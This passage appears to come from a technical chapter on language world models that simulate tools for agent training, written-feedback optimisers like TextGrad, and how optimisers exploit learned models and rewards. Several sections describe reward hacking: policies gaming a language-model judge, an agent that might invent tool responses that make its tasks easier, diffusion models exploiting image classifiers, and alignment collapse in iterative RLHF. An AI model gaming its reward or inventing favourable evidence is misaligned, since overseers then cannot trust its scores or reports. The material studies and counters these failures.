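A language world model that replaces the tool may sample much more than the response. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes out its reasoning before each prediction. A gradient from the response to the command would have to pass through all of that sampled reasoning, so replacing the tool can add more breaks in the gradient than it removes. Relaxing every token would go far beyond GRADE, which relaxed at most 64 tokens per film review. The slopes between real commands would also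 be as arbitrary as those for the switch in the two-function example. Current systems therefore sample from language world models and don't differentiate through them.

### Practising on simulated tools

The Qwen team at Alibaba built Qwen-AgentWorld in two versions, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. It simulates terminals, software projects, web search, and tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to language models. It also simulates phones, browsers, and desktop computers, representing their screens as text.

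Zuo and colleagues first trained the model to predict the next response in recorded interactions, and included texts on subjects such as law and medicine so that it could simulate specialised systems. Many tools only repeat the request, so the researchers left most of those responses out of the training loss. They then used about 7,000 examples to train the model to reason before predicting. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to improve the predictions, with scores from a language-model judge and, for some examples, a program that checked for the correct answer.

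Zuo and colleagues tested the world model on 2,170 real responses from tools and other environments. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real response and scored its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. Specialised training raised the larger version's average score from 54.7 to 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of the best general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, at 58.3. It raised the smaller version's score from 47.7 to 56.4.

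It matters more whether practice with simulated tools helps an agent use real ones. Zuo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter agent with the larger world model as its environment, then tested it on two benchmarks that use real software:

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None with simulated tools | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulated tools | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulated tools with control instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

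The control instructions described the hidden state behind each task, such as the contents of a database and the user's permissions. They also specified when the simulator should return an error or only part of a result. Practice had almost no effect without these instructions, but with them the agent solved roughly 15 more of MCPMark's 127 tasks. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from describing the hidden state and how much from the deliberate errors and partial results.

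The quality of the simulator also matters. In another test, Zuo and colleagues generated 4,000 simulated tasks for OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent platform that the world model had not been trained on. Practice in Qwen-AgentWorld raised the agent's scores on two benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. When a general-purpose Qwen model served as the simulator instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8.

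### Learning to predict the tool's response

Predicting responses can also help an agent without any practice on simulated tools. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces a method for this, RWML, in which a single model learns both to predict and to act. The agent first explores the environment. Training then shows it a history and an action, and it reasons about what will happen and writes a prediction. A separate embedding model turns the prediction and the real response into vectors. The reward is

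1 if 1 − cos(predicted, real) is below a threshold, otherwise 0

and GRPO updates the agent. The embedding model is differentiable, but RWML uses only the 0 or 1.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports tests on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and τ²-Bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers by calling tools. The agents had 7 billion and 8 billion parameters respectively. The numbers are success rates, and the main results are averages over three runs:

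| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Copying real responses word for word | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| GRPO on task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| RWML, then GRPO on task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

The control in the second row used the same data and amount of training as RWML, so most of RWML's gain must come from learning to predict and not from practice with the format. The word-for-word method trained on the same responses but damaged the agent's other abilities. In ALFWorld, RWML can't replace training on task success, but it gives that training a better starting point. RWML also reduced the share of invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench from 24.9 to 8.8 percent.

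The embedding reward worked better than a language-model judge, which sometimes rewarded responses that gamed it. But the embedding reward probably misses some serious errors. "Deleted 12 files" and "deleted 120 files" are similar sentences, so a prediction of one could fall within the threshold even if the other happened.

Zuo and colleagues found a similar effect, with larger gains on some tasks. After training only to predict responses, their 35-billion-parameter agent improved from 33.3 to 39.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and from 53.6 to 64.9 on an OpenClaw benchmark. The accuracy of its explicit predictions about the terminal also rose from 69.9 to 78.3 percent. They didn't report a format-only control, so it is less clear than for RWML how much of the gain came from better prediction.

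### An agent that writes its own tool responses

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvACE*, removed the environment from training altogether. The agent writes a tool call, writes the tool's response itself, and continues from there. A judge or a checking program rewards the finished attempt.

Ordinary GRPO doesn't train the agent on tool responses, because the agent didn't write them. In EnvACE the agent writes the tool responses itself, so they get advantages too. The method calculates one baseline for the agent's actions and another for the tool responses, and it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose one attempt succeeds after one tool call, for a reward of 1, and another fails after three, for a reward of 0. The average reward over the four tool responses is 0.25, so the response in the successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and the other three get −0.25 each.

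On τ²-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 36.7 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for ordinary GRPO. A version with separate networks for the two roles scored 35.5 percent. Xu and colleagues argue that sharing one network helps the agent learn how its environment behaves, but on this benchmark sharing accounts for only 1.2 points of the 5.5-point gain over GRPO. Averaged over three groups of tests, the agent scored 32.9 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for a 14-billion-parameter agent trained in environments built from program code.

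The results were less consistent for smaller models. The 4-billion-parameter version barely improved on its starting model overall, and its score on function calls over several turns fell from 37.3 to 29.6 percent.

This training never compares the invented responses with those of a real tool. The agent might learn to write responses that make its tasks easier, and the reward might not reveal this. Xu and colleagues warn that these responses are predictions, not verified facts, and recommend real execution and checks wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

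### Predicting the results of research code

Some world models predict only the final result. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to propose changes to the code and settings used to train other language models. The natural reward is how much a change reduces the trained model's prediction error, but measuring it requires a full training run. They estimate that one run for a fairly small model takes 45 hours on a B200, a high-end Nvidia chip. Testing 25,600 proposals this way would cost over $16 million.

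Lin and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol the records of 100 real experiments and had it predict the gain from each proposal. They used these predictions as the reward for a variant of GRPO. At three points in training, they ran some of the current proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the results to its records. From their settings, we calculate that the predictor scored about 24,600 proposals, while the whole process used 200 real runs.

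They then carried out the proposals for new tasks and measured the real gains. For ordinary left-to-right language models, the average gains were:

| Source of the proposals | Gain, in thousandths of a bit per byte |
|---|---|
| The 27-billion-parameter model before training | −7.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 experiment records | 6.2 |
| The 27-billion-parameter model after training | 17.1 |

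The trained model therefore made better proposals than the model that supplied its rewards. This is possible because a group-relative update depends mainly on how the predictor ranks proposals, and ranking several proposals can be easier than inventing a good one. When Lin and colleagues compared pairs of proposals for the same task, the predictor identified the better one only 61 to 69 percent of the time.

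Even this accuracy depended on the new experiments. In a version that kept only the original 100 records, accuracy fell from 72 percent to 37 percent as training continued. That is worse than guessing, so the update was more likely to encourage the worse of two proposals than the better one.

### How simulated tools fail

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a simulated tool makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of its responses, only 55 percent of attempts with 30 tool calls will be free of serious mistakes (0.98³⁰). After such a mistake, the agent's decisions, and possibly its reward, depend on something that couldn't have happened.

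The most obvious failure is an invented output. A world model can't reproduce the contents of a file it hasn't been given, so it has to generate something plausible. In one example from Zuo and colleagues, the model identified the random numbers a program would print as unpredictable and reproduced only their format. Web search is especially difficult because the right response depends on facts that keep changing. The best model in their comparison scored only 37.8 out of 100 on search, and factual accuracy was the weakest of the five measures overall.

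An agent trained on invented search results may also learn false facts from them. Zuo and colleagues avoided this by creating 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of made-up facts, such as a ranking of smartphones that don't exist, so the agent could neither answer from memory nor mistake what it read for real facts. After training in these worlds, a 35-billion-parameter agent improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, a test on the real web, scored here by how accurately the agent fills in the cells of a table. A 397-billion-parameter agent improved less, from 70.1 to 74.0.

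When trained with a live search engine, the smaller agent reached only 45.6 over the first 60 steps. This doesn't show that simulated search is better in general, because the simulator had instructions to withhold complete answers from its search summaries. The agent trained with the simulator therefore learned to open more pages, from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. The agent trained with live search learned to open fewer, because real summaries often contained enough information. Hiding part of each real summary might have taught the same habit, but the experiment didn't test this.

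Simulated tools can also lose track of the state. A real folder stays as the last command left it, but in a language world model the folder exists only as text in the history. If the agent deletes a file in step 3, the model must leave that file out when the agent lists the folder in step 25. Qwen-AgentWorld's simulated tool servers averaged 29 turns and over 60,000 tokens per task, so keeping track of such changes is demanding. The model must also make up anything that the description of the starting state leaves out, which probably explains much of the difference that the control instructions made.

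*C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by giving its simulator a log of everything that has happened in the session. The simulator also receives a description of each category of tool, such as email or calendars, including its usual responses and common errors. These descriptions let it imitate tools it has no examples of.

Missing rare errors are the hardest flaw to notice in a simulator, because it looks realistic most of the time without them. Recorded interactions contain few full disks or expired logins, and cleaning the data can remove those too. For phones, browsers and desktops, Zuo and colleagues excluded recordings with failures such as HTTP errors, because the failures obscured the effects of the agent's actions. Excluding them makes sense for teaching a model what a click does, but an agent that practises in that model will see fewer failed pages than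 on the real web.

Designers can put errors back into the simulation, but only the ones they think of. One of Qwen-AgentWorld's training prompts specifies a computer with 2 GB of free disk space, on which an installation must download normally and then fail while unpacking. Xi and colleagues use a separate program to inject timeouts, rate limits and expired sessions, and to change the user's requirements halfway through.

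A simulator can be useful for comparing agents despite these failures. Xi and colleagues evaluated nine language models and reported a rank correlation of 0.883 between results with simulated and real tools. At that correlation, one of the models could still rank three places higher or lower with simulated tools than with real ones. The correlation also doesn't measure how accurate the simulated success rates are, since a simulator that makes every task too easy could produce the same ranking.

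### Written feedback instead of a gradient

GRPO reduces each attempt to a single number, but a failed attempt usually produces more information, such as an error message or a list of missing files. Written-feedback methods use a language model to turn this information into a suggested change.

Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced the best-known of these methods, TextGrad, in 2024. It imitates backpropagation but uses written criticism instead of derivatives. The user describes the system as a chain of texts, in which instructions lead to a command and the command to a result. Suppose the agent used the minus sign and deleted the wrong logs. In a first call, a language model criticises the result, noting that the recent files are gone. In a second, it reads this criticism together with the command and identifies the minus sign as the mistake. In a third, it reads the instructions and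 suggests adding an example of how to select old files. Another language model, acting as the optimiser, then rewrites the instructions. If a text affects several later steps, TextGrad collects the criticism from all of them, much as backpropagation adds up derivatives.

None of this changes the language model's weights, so the method works with models available only through a paid service. The revised text can also be an answer or code. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used TextGrad to revise GPT-4o's answers to difficult science questions, which raised its accuracy from 51 to 55 percent.

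Written feedback resembles a gradient only in how information flows. For a differentiable function, a small enough step along a nonzero gradient always increases the value, and the gradient's magnitude determines roughly how much. A written suggestion has no magnitude, so the optimiser can't scale it down to take a smaller step, and the rewritten text may be worse. The chain rule combines derivatives exactly, whereas a model that attributes a failure to the wrong step passes that mistake on to every earlier step. Averaging many unbiased gradient estimates reduces their noise, but summarising many criticisms won't remove a misconception they all share.

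EnvACE provides some evidence of how much the quality of the feedback matters. Before acting with real tools, the agent can rehearse a task twice using its own invented responses, criticise both attempts and write a summary to guide the real one. Xu and colleagues compared rehearsals by the trained agent with rehearsals by the original model:

| Rehearsal | By the original model | By the trained agent |
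|---|---|---|
| Two independent attempts | 36.8% | 40.9% |
| Second attempt sees criticism of the first | 34.9% | 38.5% |

Without rehearsal, the score was 36.7 percent. Using the first attempt and its criticism as input for the second lowered the score in both cases, and with the original model the score was lower than without rehearsal. These are single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

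Later methods rely less on the comparison with backpropagation. Trace (Ching-An Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the optimiser a record of the whole execution at once, so criticism doesn't have to pass through each step in turn. GEPA (Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) has a language model review attempts and propose new prompts, then tests these prompts and keeps a varied set of the best. Agrawal and colleagues reported better average results than GRPO with up to 35 times fewer attempts. Keeping only prompts that score at least as well as the old ones guarantees that the best score on the test examples won't fall, but this guarantee comes from the testing and would hold even if the proposed prompts were random.

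Zuo and colleagues used a similar loop to write the prompts for Qwen-AgentWorld. In each round, one model analyzed the prediction errors and revised the prompt, and another compared the new predictions with real responses. They ran the loop 12 times in parallel, each time for ten rounds and with a different writing style. Human reviewers checked the final prompts.

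## How optimisers exploit learned models and rewards

A simulated tool that returns a wrong result can mislead an agent by accident. Training makes such errors more harmful because it favours the actions the model scores highest, including those that score well only because the model is wrong about them. This is called model exploitation. When it happens with a reward model, researchers usually call it reward hacking or over-optimisation.

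### Small errors with large slopes

Suppose a network learns the reward from the earlier one-joint example, −(a − 3)², with an added error of 0.01 sin(1000a). Its predictions are never wrong by more than 0.01, but, as with the rippled critic described earlier, its slope is much less accurate. The derivative of the error is 10 cos(1000a), so the slope can be wrong by up to 10. Near a = 0, the true slope is about 6, and the learned slope has the wrong sign for about 30 percent of actions.

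If gradient ascent starts at a = 0 and takes very small steps, it stops at a = 0.0022, at the top of the first ripple. The real reward there is −8.99, while a = 3 would earn 0. The error is so small that the optimiser gains almost no false reward, but it still does harm because it stops the optimiser from improving.

If the policy instead samples its action from a normal distribution with variance 1, the ripples average out and both estimators have the correct mean of 6. The variance of the pathwise estimate rises from 4 to 54, while that of the score-function estimate stays at 87. So a pathwise gradient follows such narrow errors most closely when the actions contain little noise, as when planning a single sequence of actions.

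Larger false gains are possible when an action has many components. Suppose a reward model scores images of 10,000 pixels, and its error has a slope of 0.01 or −0.01 for each pixel, with no visible pattern in the signs. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that increases the error adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10 to the predicted reward and nothing to the real one. A random change of the same size typically changes the predicted reward by about 0.1, and the best of 10,000 random changes adds only about 0.4.

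A score-function learner does better than picking the best sample because it combines information from all of them. With 10,000 samples, its gradient estimate would be accurate enough for a step of the same length to add about 7. It therefore finds the same error as the pathwise gradient, but needs thousands of evaluations instead of one backward pass. It can't learn about an error that affects none of its samples.

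A policy trained in a world model can exploit errors in the predicted dynamics, but a model-free agent trained in the real environment has no predicted dynamics to exploit. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot's hand can pass through a table to reach a cup, a policy trained in it may learn to try this, while a policy trained on the real arm hits the table and gets no reward. Both policies can exploit a faulty reward, for example by holding the hand where a camera-based reward model wrongly scores it as a grasp.

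| Training method | Errors in the reward | Errors in predicted dynamics | Errors in slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise gradient through a learned model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score-function gradient in a learned model | Yes, if sampled | Yes, if sampled | No |
| Score-function gradient in the real environment | Yes, if sampled | No | No |
| Model-free method that differentiates a critic | Yes, if sampled | No | Yes, the critic's |

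### Planning by gradient descent

The clearest measurements of model exploitation come from planning, where the optimiser adjusts a sequence of actions instead of a policy. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of planning with the same kind of learned model. The model predicts a compressed description of the next camera image, and the planner searches for actions that bring the final predicted description as close as possible to that of a goal image. Gradient descent starts with random actions and improves them by differentiating through the model. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples many action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones around them and repeats.

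Agrawal and colleagues ran the planned actions in a simulator and calculated the gap

Δ = real distance from the goal − predicted distance from the goal

On 50 new trajectories in a maze, gradient descent steadily reduced the predicted distance but not the real one, so the gap between them grew during planning. CEM reduced both, with almost no gap. One likely reason is that CEM keeps sampling around its best sequences, so an error that helps only one exact sequence soon stops affecting the search.

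Agrawal and colleagues suggest two causes and test a remedy for each. Gradient descent may lead the model into situations missing from its training data, which consists of recordings of expert behaviour. The planning objective may also have many poor local optima, because training for accurate predictions does not encourage smooth gradients.

The first remedy retrains the model on its own failures. It plans by gradient descent, runs the plan in the simulator, adds the true outcome to the data and trains the model again. The second is adversarial training, which needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it finds the small change to the state and action that most increases the model's prediction error, and trains the model to predict the recorded outcome despite that change. The table gives success rates in percent:

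| Task | Gradient descent, original model | After retraining on failures | After adversarial training | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Navigating a maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Getting past a wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reaching with an arm | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Retraining on failures helped on one of the three tasks, the maze, and didn't reduce the gap even there. Adversarial training helped on all three, reduced the gap and made the planning objective smoother, with fewer local optima. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computing power alone won't make gradient-based planning work. Three simulated tasks are thin evidence for such a broad claim, but the results show that the gradients can stay bad even when the data include the planner's own mistakes.

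Adversarial training also has a drawback, because it changes the action but keeps the recorded outcome as the target, although the changed action would have led to a different outcome. If the changes are large, the model learns to ignore differences that matter. Agrawal and colleagues found that overly large changes made planning worse.

CEM resists model errors but takes much more computing time. On the block-pushing task, gradient descent planned in seconds to a couple of minutes, while CEM took from a few minutes to more than half an hour. CEM also struggles when there are many actions to choose, and this may be because a search too weak to find a model's errors is also too weak to find a good plan. On recordings of real people, where each action had 48 components, CEM did worse over the longest horizon than gradient descent through the original model.

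### Updating a policy while it acts

An agent can also use this computation to update its policy. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (Deb, Wright and Banerjee, 2026) starts with a policy, a critic and a world model, all trained on a fixed set of recordings. Before each real action, the program takes a few gradient steps on the policy's weights, using imagined rollouts from the current state and an objective like SHAC's. It then takes one action and starts again from the new real state.

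Deb and colleagues report consistent gains over strong existing methods on 24 datasets of simulated locomotion and maze navigation. Exploitation is probably limited by two features: every rollout starts from a real state, so prediction errors can build up only over a short horizon, and the original policy learned to stay close to the recorded behaviour. However, the objective the program maximises while acting has no term to keep the policy close to the data, and changes to the policy carry over from one action to the next. Too many steps, or overly large ones, could therefore move it into situations that the model predicts badly. A similar problem arose when He and colleagues trained a muscle-control policy to copy gradient-refined actions.

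The extra computation is also large, because the world model is a diffusion model that generates each predicted state in many small steps. Replacing the diffusion model with a one-step generator kept much of the gain with a fraction of the computation.

### Reward models for images

Image generation with diffusion models separates errors in the reward from errors in the dynamics. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step, often in 50 steps, until an image remains. If we treat the model as a policy, its action is the next, slightly cleaner image. That image is also the next state, so the dynamics don't have to be learned and add no errors. Because the actions are continuous, the gradient of a reward model can pass back through all the steps, which it can't do for sampled text.

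In 2023, three research groups tested the two kinds of gradient on this problem. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used the score-function gradient. Its method, DDPO, adds random noise at every step, so each step has a known probability. The rewards included the size of the compressed image file, how well another AI model's description of the image matched the prompt, and the score from an aesthetics predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10.

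In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) instead backpropagated the reward's gradient through the sampling steps. Their method, DRaFT, maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than the algorithms of Black and colleagues. One of those algorithms, DDPO, needed 50,000 reward evaluations to reach a score of 7.4.

DRaFT worked best when it differentiated through only the last few steps, or only the last one. The gradients exploded over more steps, and capping their size only partly solved the problem. A version that averaged the last step's gradient over several noise samples was about twice as fast as the basic last-step version.

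The images improved at first, but eventually the model produced very similar high-scoring pictures. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues rewarded the diffusion model for pictures of, say, a mouse that an image classifier would label as a cat. The fine-tuned model kept the mouse's shape but gave it cat-like textures, which exploited the classifier's reliance on texture.

A diffusion model fine-tuned on one predictor of human preferences also scored fairly well on a different one, so not all of the gain came from exploiting the reward. The score on the second predictor is better evidence of real improvement than a high score on the training reward, although two predictors of the same kind of judgement may share some errors.

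Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) report a more extreme failure in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. When their method, AlignProp, differentiated all 50 steps, the model collapsed within two passes through the training data and produced the same image for every prompt. They fixed this by differentiating a random number of steps, between 0 and 50, in each update. They report that AlignProp then reached higher rewards than score-function training in fewer training steps, and that people preferred its images. Storing everything for a full backward pass would have taken about a terabyte of memory, but they cut this to 15 gigabytes by training a small set of added weights and recomputing intermediate results.

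*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, a 2025 survey, says that differentiating the reward is faster and often performs better, but can be risky when the reward model is imperfect. Score-function methods such as DDPO also have problems. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) attributes DDPO's loss of diversity to over-optimisation in the early, noisy steps, and reports that training a sliding window of steps preserves more variety.

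### The same reward with both gradients

The most direct comparison since then is *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025). It trained a fast diffusion model, which takes 8 or 5 steps, to match a slow one that takes 256 or 50. The reward was the similarity between the two models' images, measured by one or four pretrained image networks. *ReDiF* maximised this reward once with PPO and once by direct backpropagation, with the same starting point, data and number of epochs.

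The results are FID scores, which measure how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. Lower scores are better, and the figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

| Image set and reward | FID before training | Backpropagation | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one network | 35.0 | 21.7 ± 1.3 | 18.8 ± 2.0 |
| ImageNet, four networks | 35.0 | 19.8 ± 0.2 | 18.6 ± 1.6 |
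| COCO, one network | 31.5 | 31.8 ± 0.2 | 27.4 ± 0.8 |
| COCO, four networks | 31.5 | 29.6 ± 0.6 | 26.4 ± 0.8 |

In all four cases, PPO had the better average and its images covered more of the variety in the real ones. On ImageNet with four networks, though, the difference in averages was smaller than the variation between PPO's runs.

Tighkhorshid and colleagues give exploitation as one possible reason, since backpropagation follows the exact slope of the image networks on every sample, while PPO follows it only on average, smoothed by the policy's noise. But backpropagation also covered only some of the steps, to fit in memory, and used a version of the sampler without added noise. On COCO with one network, its result was slightly worse than before training, which could mean that it exploited the reward or that it barely learned anything useful.

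PPO also over-optimised. Tighkhorshid and colleagues extended a COCO run from 20 epochs to 50, and by epoch 35 the images had structured artefacts that the reward didn't penalise. Because rewards could stay high or keep rising after the images stopped improving, they chose the length of training by checking FID on separate images. Over-optimisation also began later with 64 × 64 pixel images than with 512 × 512 ones, which fits the earlier point that more inputs give an optimiser more errors to exploit.

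### Ensembles, uncertainty penalties and short rollouts

Training an ensemble of several models on the same data from different starting weights can help guard against model errors. The models' predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. Averaging the predictions also reduces errors that differ between the models. If five models each have a ripple like 0.01 sin(1000a), with peaks in different places, averaging them reduces the typical error in the slope by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Training and running five models takes about five times as much computation as using one, and averaging does not reduce an error that all five share.

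The designer can also penalise disagreement. MOPO, a method from 2020 for learning from fixed recordings, replaces the predicted reward with

r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. M3, the game-playing agent from an earlier section, does the opposite and pays a bonus for disagreement. It can afford to, because it can visit the unfamiliar situation and learn what happens there, while an agent that learns only from recordings can't. RWM-U, a 2025 extension of the Robotic World Model, uses an ensemble and an uncertainty penalty with PPO to train robots from recorded data.

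Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 4. With λ = 1, their scores are 4.5 and 4, so the agent chooses the familiar action. If both reward predictions were correct, the penalty has reduced the agent's reward by 3. The uncertainty estimate is also learned, so a strong optimiser may find bad actions for which all the models predict similarly high rewards.

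Short rollouts from recorded states also limit exploitation, because they stay closer to the data. But they rely more on the critic, and if it overestimates some final states, the optimiser will steer towards those.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Most training on reward models includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For a penalty based on KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best possible policy has a simple form:

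p(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here p₀(x) is the starting policy's probability of output x, r is the predicted reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose 90 percent of a model's outputs are ordinary, with a reward of 0, and 10 percent are good, with a reward of 1. One output in a million is worthless, but the reward model gives it 3. Weakening the penalty changes the best policy as follows:

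| β | Good outputs | Worthless outputs with a high score | Predicted reward | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.002% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 0.6% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 78% | 17% | 1.30 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 99.98% | 3.00 | 0.0002 |

The predicted reward keeps rising, while the real reward rises and then collapses. A strong penalty prevents the collapse, but with β = 1 the model also misses most of the available improvement. The penalty applies equally to good and bad changes, so the designer still needs an independent measure of quality to choose β.

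Without any penalty, optimising even a perfect reward model reduces diversity. If one picture scores 7.1 and all others score 7.0, the policy with the highest expected reward always produces that picture. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) makes this argument against the view of Clark and colleagues that collapse reveals deficiencies in the reward. It adds that randomly switching off parts of the reward model during training doesn't help, because the result is just another reward with its own maximum. The argument explains why outputs become alike, but not why they become bad, which requires an error in the reward.

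Clark and colleagues tried keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original with a KL penalty and early stopping, but got the best results from scaling down the fine-tuned weight changes after training, which lets a designer adjust the compromise without retraining. Methods that learn from recordings often keep the policy close to the data by rewarding it for choosing recorded actions, or by lowering the estimated value of unlikely ones. For diffusion models, *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that each optimisation step in several recent methods amounts to maximising reward on stored samples under a penalty for divergence.

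### Retraining on exploited cases

If a policy exploits an error in the model, researchers can collect correct labels for those cases and retrain the model. This worked for Lin and colleagues' predictor of research results, whose accuracy fell below chance without new experiments, but Agrawal and colleagues' results show that it doesn't always help. It also requires real experiments, simulator runs or human judgements to provide the labels.

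Repeatedly retraining the reward model on the current policy's outputs can even make its errors worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) studied this form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The policy influences its future reward model, but ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed. The paper shows that the policy can settle into producing poor responses that score highly, and that retraining the reward model on those responses can reinforce the errors behind the high scores. In the paper's small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

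Their remedy adds the missing influence to the reward:

effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is how much the retrained reward model's parameters would shift if we added one more example of response y to prompt x, and g is how the average reward changes with those parameters. Suppose a reward model gives every response the same score, and retraining sets that score to the responses' average true value. If the current score is 5 and a response has a true value of 2, training on that response lowers the score, and the correction is −3. The effective reward is therefore 2, the response's true value, even though the reward model gives every response the same score.

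Calculating the exact correction takes too much computation for a large network, so Gauthier and colleagues use an approximation. They report that it prevented the collapse in controlled environments and in training a billion-parameter language model. The argument assumes that the new labels are correct, so if a response can fool the labellers, the corrected reward will have the same flaw.

### Are stronger gradients less safe?

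Under the penalties in the table above, the best policy depends on the reward, the starting policy and β, but not on how the optimiser estimates its gradient. If a pathwise learner and a score-function learner both reached that policy, they would exploit the reward equally. A pathwise learner would usually reach it sooner, so after the same number of updates it would have exploited the reward more. This is a good reason to check its outputs more often and stop it earlier.

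In practice, optimisers can also end at different policies, because they rarely reach the best one and where they stop depends on noise, step size and local optima. Narrow errors affect a noiseless pathwise optimiser most, as in the sine example. The maze experiment supports this, because CEM's plans worked almost as well as the model predicted and the gradient planner's didn't. After adversarial training, however, the same gradient planner matched or beat CEM on all four tasks in the table. The danger therefore depends on the model's slopes as well as on the strength of the optimiser.

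A fair test would compare the quality of the two methods' outputs at the same predicted reward, or at the same distance from the starting policy. The image-generation comparisons here don't do this. DRaFT's 200-fold figure measures how quickly it raises the score, not image quality at a given score. *ReDiF* compares methods after the same number of training epochs, so PPO's better images there could come from exploiting the reward less or from optimising it more effectively.

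Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made comparisons of this kind for language models in 2022, using a second reward model in place of human judgement. They tested PPO against picking the best of several responses, neither of which differentiates the reward. PPO moved much further from the starting policy for a similar improvement, but the two methods looked much more alike at equal predicted reward. Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a method has exploited its reward, and a comparison that includes direct backpropagation should report both distance and predicted reward.

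Fast optimisation can also be useful for safety. Clark and colleagues point out that a method which quickly finds the gap between a reward and what its designers wanted can help them correct the reward. A developer could test a reward model by running strong gradient optimisation against it, examine the outputs, and fix the reward model's errors before using it to train a system for release.

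## Enforcing safety constraints through a world model

A world model can help to prevent harm, even though a strong optimiser can exploit its errors. Suppose the robot arm shares its workspace with a person. A model-free learner training on the real arm finds out that a fast swing is dangerous by hitting someone. A learner with a model can predict the collision and reject the swing before the arm moves. If it practises mostly in the model, it also needs fewer real trials, so fewer can go wrong.

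A model also keeps facts separate from goals. Its prediction that the hand will pass 20 centimetres from the person's face doesn't depend on the minimum distance the designer sets. If the designer raises that distance from 15 to 30 centimetres, the model stays valid and only the rule changes, whereas a critic has to relearn its values. This works only if the model represents whatever the new rule is about, which the value-equivalent model in the vase example did not.

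### Constrained training

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but the designer has to guess its size. If the penalty is too small, the agent accepts harm as a price worth paying, and if it is too large, the agent may do nothing at all. In constrained training, the designer sets a limit instead. The agent receives a cost alongside the reward, such as 1 for every step in which it touches a person, and training looks for the policy π with

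the highest J_R(π) for which J_C(π) ≤ b

Here J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost and b is the limit. Researchers often combine the two into one objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ [ J_C(π) − b ]

The multiplier λ is a penalty weight that is adjusted automatically during training. After each policy update, λ rises if the cost is above the limit and falls if it is below.

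For example, suppose a delivery robot crosses a busy corridor at speed v. Its return is 4v, its expected cost is v², and the limit is 1. For a given λ, the best speed is 2/λ. If λ starts at 1 and each update adds 0.2 times the excess cost, training goes as follows:

| Updates of λ | λ | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
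| Many | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The robot exceeds the limit throughout training and only approaches it at the end. In a world model, these violations harm nobody. But the limit applies to an average, so a policy with zero cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 100 in the next still meets it. And when J_C comes from a learned model, a harm that the model fails to predict doesn't raise λ.

### SafeDreamer

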